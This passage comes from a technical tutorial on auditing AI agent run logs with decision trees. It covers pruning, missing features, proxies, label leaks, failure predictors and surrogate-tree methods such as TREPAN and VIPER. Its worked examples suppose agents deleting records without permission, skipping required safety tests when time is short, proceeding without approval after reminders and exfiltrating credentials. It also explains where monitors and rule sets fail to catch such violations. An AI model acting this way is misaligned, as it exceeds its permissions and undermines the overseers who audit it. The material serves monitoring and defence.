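The split doesn't change the error count, so its α in cost-complexity pruning is zero, and CART removes it before applying any penalty. Reduced-error pruning also removes it, because the tree makes as many errors on the held-out runs with the split as without it. C4.5's error estimate is about 25.6 with the split and 23.9 without it, so C4.5 replaces the split with a single leaf. All three methods delete the most informative rule in the log.

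Pruning keeps the split only if a split below it isolates a group of runs that are mostly violations. For example, if a lower split isolated 20 runs containing 12 of the 15 violations with a visible credential, the leaf for those runs would predict "violation" and the branch would reduce the number of errors.

Turning off pruning may not be enough to keep the rule. *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking* (Provost and Domingos, 2003) also had to turn off collapsing, a little-known step that C4.5 performs even when it grows an "unpruned" tree. Collapsing removes branches, such as the credential split, that correct no errors on the training runs.

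### Pruning on cost, probability or ranking

*Pruning Decision Trees with Misclassification Costs* (Bradford, Kunz and colleagues, 1998) gives a medical example of the problem. A tree makes 5 errors in 100 cases with or without a particular branch, so ordinary pruning removes the branch. But if calling a sick person healthy is ten times as bad as the reverse, removing the branch raises the weighted total of errors from 5 to 50.

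To adapt CART's method, the auditor only has to replace the error rate in the formula with the average loss per run. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the credential split reduces the total loss over 10,000 runs by the equivalent of 215 false alarms. Its α is therefore 215/10,000, or 0.0215, and CART keeps the split at any smaller penalty. But if the stated ratio is so low or so high that both leaves get the same label, CART still removes the split.

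C4.5's estimate is harder to adapt. Bradford and colleagues tried applying its upper limits to each label separately, but the probabilities did not add up to one, and the variants they tested performed poorly. There are many alternatives, and *A Survey of Cost-Sensitive Decision Tree Induction Algorithms* (Lomax and Vadera, 2013) lists over 50 tree learners that take costs into account.

An auditor who can't assign costs to errors can instead judge a tree by the probabilities in its leaves. *Log-loss* is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the tree gave to the label that occurred. On the 10,000-run log, a tree with a single leaf has a log-loss of 0.0208 bits, and the credential split lowers it to 0.0123. Reduced-error pruning can use log-loss on the held-out runs instead of the error count. The leaves need smoothing first, because the loss is infinite if a label occurs that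 the tree gave a probability of zero.

Bradford and colleagues also tested a method that removes a split only if the label probabilities below it are close to those above it. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler distance, which equals information gain when the leaves are not smoothed, and set the threshold at 0.01. The credential split has a distance of about 0.009 bits, so this method would delete it as well. Bradford and colleagues report that adjusting the threshold to the dataset can radically improve results. For a log with few violations, the auditor could set the threshold as a share of the log's entropy. The credential split removes 41% of that entropy.

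Pruning on ranking quality would also keep the split, because a single leaf gives every run the same rank.

The simplest alternative is not to prune. Provost and Domingos point out that pruning removes accidental differences in probability, but also real ones that don't change the predicted label. They built C4.4, a version of C4.5 that doesn't prune or collapse the tree and uses Laplace smoothing in the leaves. On 100,000 artificial cases with one numeric feature, C4.5 found the best single split but estimated the probabilities badly, while C4.4's estimates were close to the true values.

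Bradford and colleagues reached a similar result on ten datasets, with errors on the rarer label weighted 10 or 100 times as heavily as the others. Unpruned trees with smoothed leaves did about as well as pruned ones on weighted error and on the quality of their probabilities. Pruning mainly helped by making the trees smaller, sometimes ten times smaller.

These results support leaving a tree unpruned if it is used to rank runs for review, but they give less support to treating its small leaves as findings. If violations are rare, the smoothing should again follow the proportions in the log. Provost and Domingos also found that averaging many trees improved rankings substantially, but an auditor can't read the average as a set of rules.

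### What a depth limit costs

Many auditors will want a tree that fits on a page, so they may limit its depth to three or four levels. With yes-or-no features, that allows at most 8 or 16 leaves, and no rule has more than four conditions. Catlett cites Michie as arguing that experts can understand a tree only if it stays within a small "human window".

But a depth limit stops every branch at the same level, however strong the evidence for the next split. In the 400-run log, a greedy learner that begins by splitting on start time needs three levels to split on both flags. If it splits on two irrelevant columns first, it needs four levels, and a three-level tree would show no sign of the pattern.

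A depth limit also restricts how many separate circumstances a tree can describe, even if each one is simple. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in six unrelated situations, each marked by a single feature. A tree has to test all six features to establish that a run involves none of these situations. A four-level tree can test at most four before it reaches a leaf, so runs with only one of the other two situations end up in the same leaf as ordinary safe runs. A greedy learner tends to test for the common situations first, and is therefore likely to leave out the rarest. A rule list avoids this limit because each rule can start with a different feature.

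If the tree must be small, it is better to grow a large one and cut it down than to stop at a fixed depth. Catlett's program repeatedly removes the branch that can be cut with the fewest added expected errors relative to the reduction in size, until the tree fits a limit set by the user. In all ten of his domains, trees grown on the full training set and pruned this way were more accurate than trees of the same size grown on a tenth of the data, though in nine of the ten the pruned trees were less accurate than the full trees. An auditor looking for rare violations would have to make the program weight errors by their seriousness instead of just counting them, or it would delete the credential split too.

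The auditor can keep the full tree on file, publish the small one, and list the violations the small tree misses. In the 10,000-run log, a tree with only the credential split misses five violations, few enough for the auditor to read all the transcripts and describe each one in the audit report.

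## What the chosen features cannot show

A tree can only test conditions that someone recorded and turned into a column. Pruning, class weights and exhaustive search use only those columns, so they cannot recover a condition that was left out.

Suppose the 16-run log had no column for run length. Four of its runs had extra write access and no conflicting instructions, and their rows would look like this:

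| Extra write access | Conflicting instructions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | safe |
| yes | no | safe |
| yes | no | safe |
| yes | no | violation |

Every possible test sends these four runs down the same branch, so they always end up in the same leaf. The learner can label that leaf "safe" and misclassify one run, or report a violation rate of 25%, but no tree can separate the violation from the other three runs.

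An auditor can calculate this limit before growing a tree. The auditor sorts the runs into groups with identical features and counts the runs with the rarer label in each group. Dividing the total by the number of runs gives the lowest error rate that any tree could reach on that log:

Lowest error rate = Σ min(vₓ, sₓ) / N

The sum is over every combination x of feature values in the table, vₓ and sₓ are the numbers of violations and safe runs with that combination, and N is the number of runs. Without the length column, the limit for the 16-run log is 1/16. If the 400-run log had only the column "deletion requested", the limit would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

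The calculation is useful only if many runs have the same features. If the table includes exact start times or run ID numbers, nearly every row is unique and the limit is zero.

Real agent logs contain many runs that look alike but end differently. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) described coding agents' runs by the files the agents opened and the functions they read and edited, and compared these with the correct fix. For five capable models on two agent frameworks, 60–69% of failed runs had edited at least half of the functions that the correct fix changed. Kim and colleagues note that if two agents edit the same function in different ways, they get identical scores for editing, even if only one fixes the bug.

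An agent may act differently each time it attempts a task, so a group with both labels doesn't always mean that a column is missing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied logs in which the same agent tried the same task several times. In three collections, 22–28% of the agent–task pairs included both successes and failures. In two others, with ten attempts per task, the figure was 35–41%. No column whose value is fixed before a run starts can separate the successes from the failures in these pairs.

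### Missing features, proxies, leaks and lost order

A set of features can fail in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

A *missing feature* is a relevant condition that has no column. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found an example among 12 small bug fixes that all 19 of their coding agents failed to make. They compared these tasks on 90 features with 25 similarly small fixes that every agent made. Only five features differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce, although the strongest differences were probably not due to chance.

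Mehtiyev and Assunção then read the runs of the best agents. The agents found the right file in all 12 tasks, but in ten they misjudged where to make the fix or how broad it should be, for example by repairing the place where the symptom appeared instead of its cause. None of the 90 features described this error, and the researchers discovered it only by reading transcripts. Reading transcripts is also the best way for an auditor to find a missing feature.

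A *proxy* is a recorded feature that stands in for a missing one because the two tend to occur together. Suppose the 400-run log doesn't record whether the settings permit deletion but does record the customer's region. Deletion is permitted in 90% of the runs from the north and 10% of those from the south, whether or not a user requested it. The tree would then contain the rule "if a user requests deletion and the customer is in the south, expect a violation", with a precision of 90%. If the company later permitted deletion everywhere, every run this rule flagged would be safe. The company might also waste time investigating its southern customers.

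A *leak* is a feature whose value depends on the outcome. Suppose a monitor stops the agent as soon as it deletes records without permission. Runs with violations will then be short, and the tree may contain the rule "if the run took fewer than ten steps, expect a violation". The rule fits the log very well but can't predict anything, because the monitor cuts the run short only after the violation has happened. To avoid leaks, the auditor should check at which step each feature's value was settled, and use only what the log contained before the violation.

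Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their features, which can only be calculated by someone who knows the correct fix. The features can therefore help explain a failure afterwards, but a monitor can't use them while the agent is working.

Turning a run into a single row can lose the *order of events*, as it did for the sales-report run. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It normally looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description, and then calls the tool for a department. If it calls the department's tool first, something may be wrong, but a table that records only which tools it called would not show the change in order.

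Their system learns from normal runs which tools have to come before others and which can swap places. It also checks whether each call makes sense given the patient's symptoms. They tested it on a medical and a purchasing scenario, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. It scored 0.93 and 0.96 on *F1*, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Kim and colleagues found five runs in which the order of the agent's actions decided the outcome. Each agent wrote the correct fix partway through and later overwrote it. When the researchers submitted the earlier versions, all five passed the tests. A column for "wrote the correct fix at some point" would contain "yes" for these failed runs, as it would for successful ones.

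### Why failed runs are longer

A missing feature can reverse a rule, such as one based on run length. HarnessAudit found that violations accumulate as runs get longer, and several studies of coding agents reported that failed runs are longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção tested whether run length distinguishes failure from success. They labelled runs by whether the agent solved its task, not by whether it broke a safety rule.

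The study covered 9,374 runs by 19 agents, which combined 14 language models with eight *frameworks*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. All the agents attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects, though a few runs were missing because of timeouts and technical failures. Every agent failed the same 55 tasks and solved the same 29, and results on the other 416 were mixed.

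The researchers first compared each agent's successful and failed runs across all tasks. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer on average, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, which it was more likely to fail, so task difficulty could explain the difference in length.

The pattern reversed in a comparison of runs on the same task, which used the 416 tasks that had both successful and failed runs. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%). Task difficulty confounded the first comparison because it influenced both run length and failure.

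A small invented table of 200 runs shows what this would do to a tree:

| Tasks | Short runs | Failed | Long runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Hard | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| All | 100 | 32 (32%) | 100 | 58 (58%) |

Long runs fail less often than short ones on both easy and hard tasks, but more often overall because most of them are attempts at hard tasks. If length is the only feature, splitting on it gains 0.050 bits, and the tree predicts failure for long runs and success for short ones. A company that trusted this rule might limit the number of steps, which would cut off the runs that do slightly better on each kind of task.

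If the table also has a column for difficulty, splitting on it gains 0.225 bits, so the learner uses it first. On both sides of that split, long runs fail less often than short runs. Pruning by error count would remove the splits on length, as it removed the credential split, because they change none of the predicted labels.

Logs rarely have a column for difficulty, but an auditor can estimate it for each run from how often the other runs of the same task failed. Including the run itself would leak its label into the new column. If a task has only two runs, for example, the run's own label would count for half of the failure rate.

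The comparison within tasks doesn't prove that longer runs cause success either, because it holds the task constant but compares different agents. Stronger agents may tend to take more steps, in which case length would partly be a proxy for the agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge this confounder. They had only one run for each pair of agent and task, so they couldn't hold both constant.

The same caution applies to the features the researchers found more consistent than length. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). They suggest that a monitor could use early editing as a warning sign.

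But they also found that agents hardly changed these habits from simple tasks to complex ones. An agent built on Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately, while one built on Claude 4 Sonnet waited nine or ten steps. In a log that mixes several agents, "edited early" may therefore mostly identify the weaker models. A correlation across agents can't show whether "edited early" would distinguish a single agent's failed runs from its successful ones.

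### Recognising hard tasks instead of failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues addressed this gap by comparing repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. They wanted to know what *failure predictors* had really learned. These programs try to tell from an unfinished run whether it will fail. Recent ones seem good at ranking failed runs above successful ones, often with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94.

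An example from their paper shows how misleading this can be. An agent attempts two bugs ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs gives every attempt at the easier bug a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs, but only 0.50 over the ten attempts at either bug, the same as guessing, because those attempts all have the same score.

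This happens on a large scale because a benchmark contains many tasks. In the collections examined, over 99.93% of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC were between runs of different agent–task pairs. A predictor given only each task's difficulty for each agent reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall and exactly 0.50 within tasks.

Early in a run, predictors that looked at the run itself were barely better than those that did not, with a within-task AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. The AUROC improved later in the run and was higher for weaker agents. In simulations, stopping unpromising runs early to save compute became worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

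These results also concern failed tasks rather than safety violations, which may be easier or harder to predict. But a tree grown on a log with many tasks could have the same weakness. It might help a company decide which tasks need human approval, yet be useless to a monitor deciding whether to stop a particular run. To find out whether the tree suits the second use, an auditor should check how well it ranks violations above safe runs *of the same task*.

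This check is hard when violations are rare. The 20 violations in the 10,000-run log come from at most 20 tasks, and some of those tasks may have only one run. An auditor with access to the agent would have to run them again. If an agent breaks a rule in a share q of its runs on a task, the chance that r runs include both labels is:

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

For a task with a violation rate of 15%, three runs would include both labels 38% of the time, and ten runs 80% of the time.

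### Richer tests

Some of these faults come from the form of the tests rather than the log. For instance, the log records the order of events, but that order is lost when someone reduces each run to yes-or-no columns. Several researchers have therefore given tree learners more expressive tests to choose from.

#### Patterns in time

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) developed *grammar-based decision trees* in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*. The grammar is a set of rules that determines which logical expressions the learner may build. Each split tests one of these expressions instead of comparing a single column with a threshold. If the grammar includes *temporal logic*, which has symbols for ideas such as "at some point" and "always", the splits can describe how a run unfolds.

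A grammar for agent logs might allow this test, where F means "now or at some later step":

F(approval request unanswered ∧ F(user sends a reminder))

The expression is true if a user sends a reminder after an approval request goes unanswered. Such a reminder might pressure an agent to continue without permission. Two ordinary columns, "request unanswered" and "reminder sent", don't record the order of events, so the row would be the same if the reminder had come first.

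Lee and colleagues applied their trees to near mid-air collisions in simulations used to develop ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also used them to sort the incidents into categories, with a readable explanation for each. This could help an auditor who has many violations to review and wants to know how many different kinds there are.

A richer grammar makes the search larger. If a log has 20 types of event, there are 380 tests of the form "A happens before B" and 6,840 of the form "A, then B, then C". Each extra test, like each extra column, is another chance of an accidental match. No grammar can describe an event that nobody recorded.

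#### Equations between features

An ordinary numeric split compares one feature with a fixed number. Suppose an agent skips its required safety tests whenever they would take longer than the time left for the task. A tree built from ordinary splits can only approximate the condition "test time > time left" with a staircase of thresholds. If both times are spread evenly over the same range, an evenly stepped staircase with 16 leaves would misclassify about 3% of runs. A single split that compares the two features would classify every run correctly with two leaves.

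Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues extended C4.5 with splits of this kind in *Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems*. Besides the usual thresholds, their learner can test whether x < y, whether x × y is below some number, or whether two values are equal. They chose these forms because the faults they were looking for come from computer code, where such conditions are common. For example, a program might run out of memory when the width times the height of an array exceeds a limit.

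The method also chooses which inputs to test next, favouring those close to the suspected boundary between faulty and normal behaviour and those far from any already tried. Testing new inputs requires access to the system, so an auditor with only a fixed log could use the equation splits but not the input selection.

The researchers compared their method with an earlier one on bugs from a self-driving cargo vehicle, a small ground robot and ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. They reproduced each bug as a short function instead of running the vehicles. The new method described the fault more accurately in all but two cases and needed 35–50% fewer tests. For one ArduPilot bug, the tree closely matched the condition in the code.

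Richer tests did not help in the two exceptions. One bug involved nine variables, which may have been too many for the method. The other occurred when two values were not the sine and cosine of the same angle. Both values were in the data, but the list of allowed equations did not include that relation, and neither method could identify the fault.

#### Features written by a language model

An auditor can also ask a language model to read some transcripts and propose yes-or-no questions that might separate violations from safe runs, such as "Did the agent mention a deadline?" A model then answers each question for every run, and the answers become new columns. They can capture conditions that a text search would miss, and a person can still read the resulting rules.

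The columns may have all the faults described above. A model that reads the whole transcript may answer "yes" to "Did the agent become careless?" because it has seen the violation, so its answer leaks the label. The auditor should hide the label and cut the transcript off before the violation. Safe runs need a similar cut, or the length of the text will reveal the label. The auditor should also check a sample of answers by hand, as with a judge's labels.

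A model can also propose so many questions that some fit the log by chance. If it proposed 100 irrelevant questions for the 400-run log, each answered "yes" for half of the runs, about six would look at least as informative as the start time did. The auditor can guard against this by having the model propose questions from one part of the log and testing them on another. On average, fewer than one of those six would pass an equally strict second test.

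### Learning from the rules' mistakes

Even with good features, a greedy learner can miss conditions that matter only in combination. Instead of growing a tree, the program in *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with safety rules written by experts and revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

The rules consist of *predicates*, yes-or-no features of a single event in a run, such as whether a command is destructive or a robot is near a danger zone. People wrote between 16 and 24 of these for each kind of agent. If a rule matches any event in a run, the program classifies the whole run as unsafe. It improves the rules in rounds:

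1. It applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the mistakes.
2. A logic solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of the unsafe runs that the rules missed, but not of the safe runs that they wrongly flagged.
3. The program uses these predicates to propose edits to the rules. It can add a condition, an exception or a new rule, or remove a condition.
4. It keeps the edited version that scores best on the labelled runs, and stops if no version is an improvement.

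In the paper's running example, the first rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe runs in which a package manager downloads software, so the program adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a run that steals a password by a route that doesn't register as a network call. The solver finds that this run reads a credential and contacts an outside host, and the program adds a rule for that combination.

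Because the solver considers predicates in combination, it can find a pair that is informative together even if neither predicate is informative alone. The overall program is still greedy, since it keeps the best edit in each round, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that it finds the best possible rules. On runs of agents that execute code, considering several changes together instead of one at a time raised the program's F1 from 0.72 to 0.98. Without the solver, its F1 was 0.20.

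Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of agents executing Python code, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 runs of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe. They report F1 scores on held-out runs of 0.98 for the code agents and 0.93 for the robots, compared with 0.70 and 0.49 for the experts' original rules.

These runs may not have been held out. The same two scores appear elsewhere in the paper as results on the runs used to revise the rules. The robot results cover all 52 unsafe robot runs. In the code results, the error counts imply 48 unsafe runs for AutoSpec but 38 for every other method. A separate experiment is a better guide. In it, the program learned from 70% of the runs and scored 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots on the other 30%.

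Even those scores would probably be lower on a real log. The researchers told a language model to generate the safe code runs by imitating the unsafe ones while avoiding anything that would trigger the security predicates. The features therefore helped determine which runs counted as safe, which makes the two groups easier to separate. The instruction didn't work perfectly, since the experts' rules still produced 31 false alarms.

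The labels were also almost evenly balanced. AutoSpec raised two false alarms on at most 100 safe code runs, a false-alarm rate of at least 2%. At that rate it would flag about 200 safe runs in the 10,000-run log. Even if it found all 20 violations, its precision would be only 9%.

Ma and colleagues chose not to use a decision tree because they wanted small, traceable changes to rules that a company already uses, whereas a tree would replace those rules with new ones. Like a tree, however, their method can only combine predicates that someone has written. They use the mistakes that remain when the program stops to find where a new predicate is needed. An auditor can use a tree's mixed leaves in the same way, by comparing a violation with a safe run from the same leaf and looking for a difference that no column records.

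### Testing whether a feature is missing

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) proposes a statistical test for whether a model used information that is missing from the auditor's table. The paper applies it to COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, using data published by the news organisation ProPublica. The test indicated that the data probably lacked at least one key feature that COMPAS used.

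Their wider method trains two readable models on the same columns, one to reproduce the risk scores and the other to predict the actual outcomes. Differences between the models suggest where the scores depart from those outcomes. The auditor doesn't need to query the scoring system, so the method works with a fixed set of records.

An auditor can check whether the table lacks relevant information if the company has a monitor that gives every run a risk score before the outcome is known. Suppose 200 runs have identical features in the auditor's table. Of the 100 runs that the monitor scored high, 30 were violations, compared with 10 of the 100 it scored low. The table's features can't explain this difference, so the monitor must have used some relevant information that the table lacks.

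A check like this can reveal that something is missing but not what it is. It also can't detect a condition that neither the monitor nor the auditor recorded, so the table could still lack an important feature even if the scores had no relation to the outcomes within the group.

### Leaving out a protected attribute

Sometimes an auditor or a company removes a feature on purpose. If a model makes decisions about people, for example, a company may not want the rules to mention sex or race. In *Fairness-Aware Knowledge Distillation via Symbolic Knowledge Extractors*, Sabbatini and Calegari tested what happens when the learner is not allowed to split on such an attribute.

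Researchers trained four models on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and used CART to copy each model as a tree. One of the models, K-nearest neighbours, bases its prediction on the 150 most similar people in its training data. The CART tree for this model predicted a high income for well-educated men and a low one for equally well-educated women. Changing only a person's sex changed the tree's prediction for 57% of people.

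With sex barred from the splits, that figure necessarily fell to zero. The tree's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.9%. The share of women predicted to have a high income, divided by the same share for men, rose from 0.03 to 0.705, still below 0.8, a common US fairness threshold. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper also reports that the new rules predicted a high income for 38% of women and 42% of men, which would give a ratio of about 0.9.

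The remaining difference comes from proxies. One of the new rules predicts a low income for people aged 34 or under who have more than a basic level of education. It applies to 40% of the women in the data and 33% of the men, even though it doesn't use sex as a feature. Sabbatini and Calegari say that their method doesn't remove such indirect effects.

A company might reasonably prefer the restricted tree for making decisions, but it is the wrong tree for finding out what the original model does. The K-nearest-neighbours model changed its prediction for 46% of people when only their sex changed, and a tree that was not allowed to use sex could not show this. Sabbatini and Calegari say their restricted trees are not meant to be exact copies and may agree less often with the original model. An auditor should therefore keep protected attributes in the table, even if the model's owner would rather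 leave them out.

A tree can miss the attribute's effect even when the attribute is in the table. For the other three models, the ordinary CART trees could split on sex, but changing it never altered their predictions. The same change altered the predictions of the models they were copying for between 32% and 45% of people.

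## Trees that copy a model's decisions

The trees that missed the effect of sex were *surrogate trees*, which reproduce another model's outputs. To build one, an auditor uses the model's decisions as labels instead of the correct answers, then grows a tree as usual. CART's surrogate splits, which handle missing values, are unrelated.

*Fidelity* measures how good the copy is. It is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the tree and the model agree:

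Fidelity = inputs on which the tree and the model agree / all inputs tested

Accuracy instead compares the tree with the correct labels, and a tree can copy the model well without being accurate, or the reverse. Suppose the company behind the 16-run log has a monitor that should detect violations but flags exactly the runs of more than 50 steps. A tree with one split on length copies the monitor perfectly.

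| Tree | Fidelity to the monitor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One split, on length | 100% | 50% |
| The four-leaf tree grown from the true labels | 50% | 100% |

The monitor misses three of the six violations and flags five safe runs. An auditor examining the monitor needs the one-split tree, because it reproduces these mistakes and shows what causes them. The four-leaf tree classifies every run correctly but does not show that the monitor uses only length.

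### What queries add to a fixed log

The lowest splits in a tree are based on few logged runs, only four in the 16-run log. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this shortage by using the model as an *oracle*, which returns a label for any input.

Suppose only six logged requests meet the conditions on one branch of the refund system's tree: order over €200, no receipt, customer abroad. The auditor can write a thousand more requests that meet these conditions, vary everything else, and submit them to the system. A feature that matched the six logged decisions by luck is very unlikely to match a thousand new ones.

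Queries return only the system's own decisions, though, so auditors who want to learn when an agent breaks a rule still need someone to label every new run.

The auditor also has to decide which new inputs to create, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

### TREPAN (1996)

Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, builds a tree from a trained neural network in these steps:

1. Submit every training case to the network and use its answers as the labels.
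2. Pick the leaf where a split could improve fidelity the most.
3. Gather at least 1,000 cases for that leaf. If there are too few real ones, generate more that meet every condition on the path, drawing each feature's value at random from its distribution in the training data.
4. Find the single test with the highest gain ratio, then try to improve it by adding conditions.
5. Query the network about each new branch until it is clear whether nearly all inputs there get the same answer. If they do, the branch becomes a final leaf.
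6. Return to step 2 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree has 15 splits.

In step 2, TREPAN scores each leaf n as:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04, while a leaf with 2% of the inputs and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.01. TREPAN splits the common leaf first and may hit its size limit before it splits the rare one.

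The tests in step 4 can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". On the 16-run log, one such test would be whether a run has at least two of these three features: extra write access, conflicting instructions, and more than 50 steps. This test catches all six violations, with between one and three false alarms.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, using networks with at most 40 hidden units, which is tiny by today's standards. They measured accuracy and fidelity on held-out cases.

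| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Splits in the C4.5 tree | Splits in the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

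Trees that TREPAN grew to copy a network were more accurate than trees that C4.5 grew from the original labels, although the difference on the promoter data could be due to chance. TREPAN's trees had fewer splits, but each split could contain several conditions.

On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed in 14.3% of cases. Because there are only two labels, either the tree or the network was right each time, and the accuracy figures imply that the tree was right in about two-fifths of those cases. This helps someone who wants a good classifier, but an auditor who relied on the tree to study the network would miss some of the network's errors.

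### Model extraction (2017)

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate inputs that make no sense, such as a refund request for an order that was delivered but never dispatched. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduces this problem by fitting bell-shaped clusters to the training data and drawing new inputs from them. Feature values that occur together in the data then tend to occur together in the generated inputs, although the method still treats features as independent within each cluster.

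At each node, the program draws inputs that meet the conditions on the path to that node, labels them with the model, and makes the best greedy split. The paper proves that, as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the one that greedy splitting would produce with unlimited data.

This guarantee rules out splits chosen by chance, but not the errors that come from choosing each split by its immediate gain alone. If a model followed the balanced XOR pattern of the 400-run log, unlimited queries would remove the start time's accidental gain, but splitting on either flag would still give no gain. The theorem also requires the ideal greedy tree to be well defined, which it wouldn't be if every gain were zero.

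In tests with 31-node trees, the method copied every model better than CART, which used only the training data. The differences were usually small. For a random forest that identified the origin of wines, the method's tree had an F1 score of 0.938 against the forest's own outputs, compared with 0.890 for CART's tree.

One test used a controller that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The new tree chose the same action as the controller on 86.8% of test states, and CART's tree did so on 83.8%. But when each tree controlled the cart, the new one received a reward of 190.0 and CART's received 35.6, compared with 200 for the original controller.

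### VIPER (2018)

A small gap between the tree and the original controller can matter a lot because a controller's actions determine which states it reaches next. The original controller's log contains only states that a good controller reaches. Once the tree makes a mistake, it may be in a state that its training data never covered, where it is likely to make another.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with a program called VIPER. It builds on DAGGER, an earlier method that collects states from the copy's own behaviour:

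1. Run the original controller and record the states it meets, with its action in each.
2. Draw a training set from the recorded states, favouring those where a mistake would be expensive, and grow a tree on it with CART.
3. Let the tree control the system, record the states that *it* meets, and look up what the original controller would have done in each.
4. Add these to the earlier records and return to step 2.
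5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight of a state s in step 2 is:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the original controller carries on from s. Q(s, a) is the total if the first action is a and the controller then takes over. The weight is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) over all possible actions, which is the reward lost by taking the worst action first.

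Suppose an agent expects 100 points in each of two states. In one, it chooses which file to open first, and the worst choice still leaves 99 points. In the other, it could delete the live database, which leaves 0. The weights are 1 and 100, so VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often as the first.

These weights reflect only what the designers rewarded. If the reward doesn't penalise a safety violation, VIPER won't copy the controller more carefully in states where one could occur just because of that risk. When a network gives only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability as Q. The weight then reflects how much more likely the network is to take its usual action than a different one, which may have little to do with the harm the different action would cause.

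The paper also constructs a task in which agreement with the oracle is a poor guide to performance. One policy differs from the oracle in only a small share of the states it visits but earns nothing, while another differs in a much larger share and earns almost the maximum. The paper proves that weighting disagreements by how much reward they lose ranks these two policies correctly and gives a better performance guarantee than DAGGER's. The guarantee does not extend to VIPER, because the proof requires convexity, which decision trees lack.

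VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's. With fewer than 1,000 nodes, they performed perfectly on the cart-and-pole task, on a simplified version of the video game Pong, and on Atari Pong when given the objects' positions instead of the screen image. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes VIPER as a popular algorithm. VIPER's trees were still larger than necessary, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which searches over whole trees instead.

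VIPER was designed to replace the network with a decision tree that a program could check. A tree divides the possible states into regions with one action each, so standard tools can look for a state that leads to failure. For simplified Pong, the check found a case in which the tree would lose. It also proved that with a slightly longer paddle, the tree would never lose.

The proof applies to the tree and not to the network it copied, so a company benefits from the proof only if it lets the tree make the decisions instead of the network. People may also not be able to understand a tree that software can check. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone can trace which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

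### What the copies revealed

Surrogate trees have exposed serious faults in models that appeared to perform very well. Bastani, Kim and Bastani trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time to recurrence as a feature, which leaks the answer. That feature appeared in all ten trees they extracted and was the first split in six.

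#### Shortcuts in network security

Finding faults that nobody planted is a harder test for these trees. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, examined published models that classify internet traffic. Their program, Trustee, repeatedly grows a tree on a random part of the data, finds cases where the tree and the model disagree, and adds those cases, labelled with the model's answers, to the data. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity to the model and cuts it down to the few branches that cover the most inputs. It repeats the whole process and returns the tree that agrees best with the others, which makes an unrepresentative tree less likely.

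One neural network distinguished traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted connection, from other traffic, with reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. A tree with three splits reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data. Each split tested a single byte near the start of the recording.

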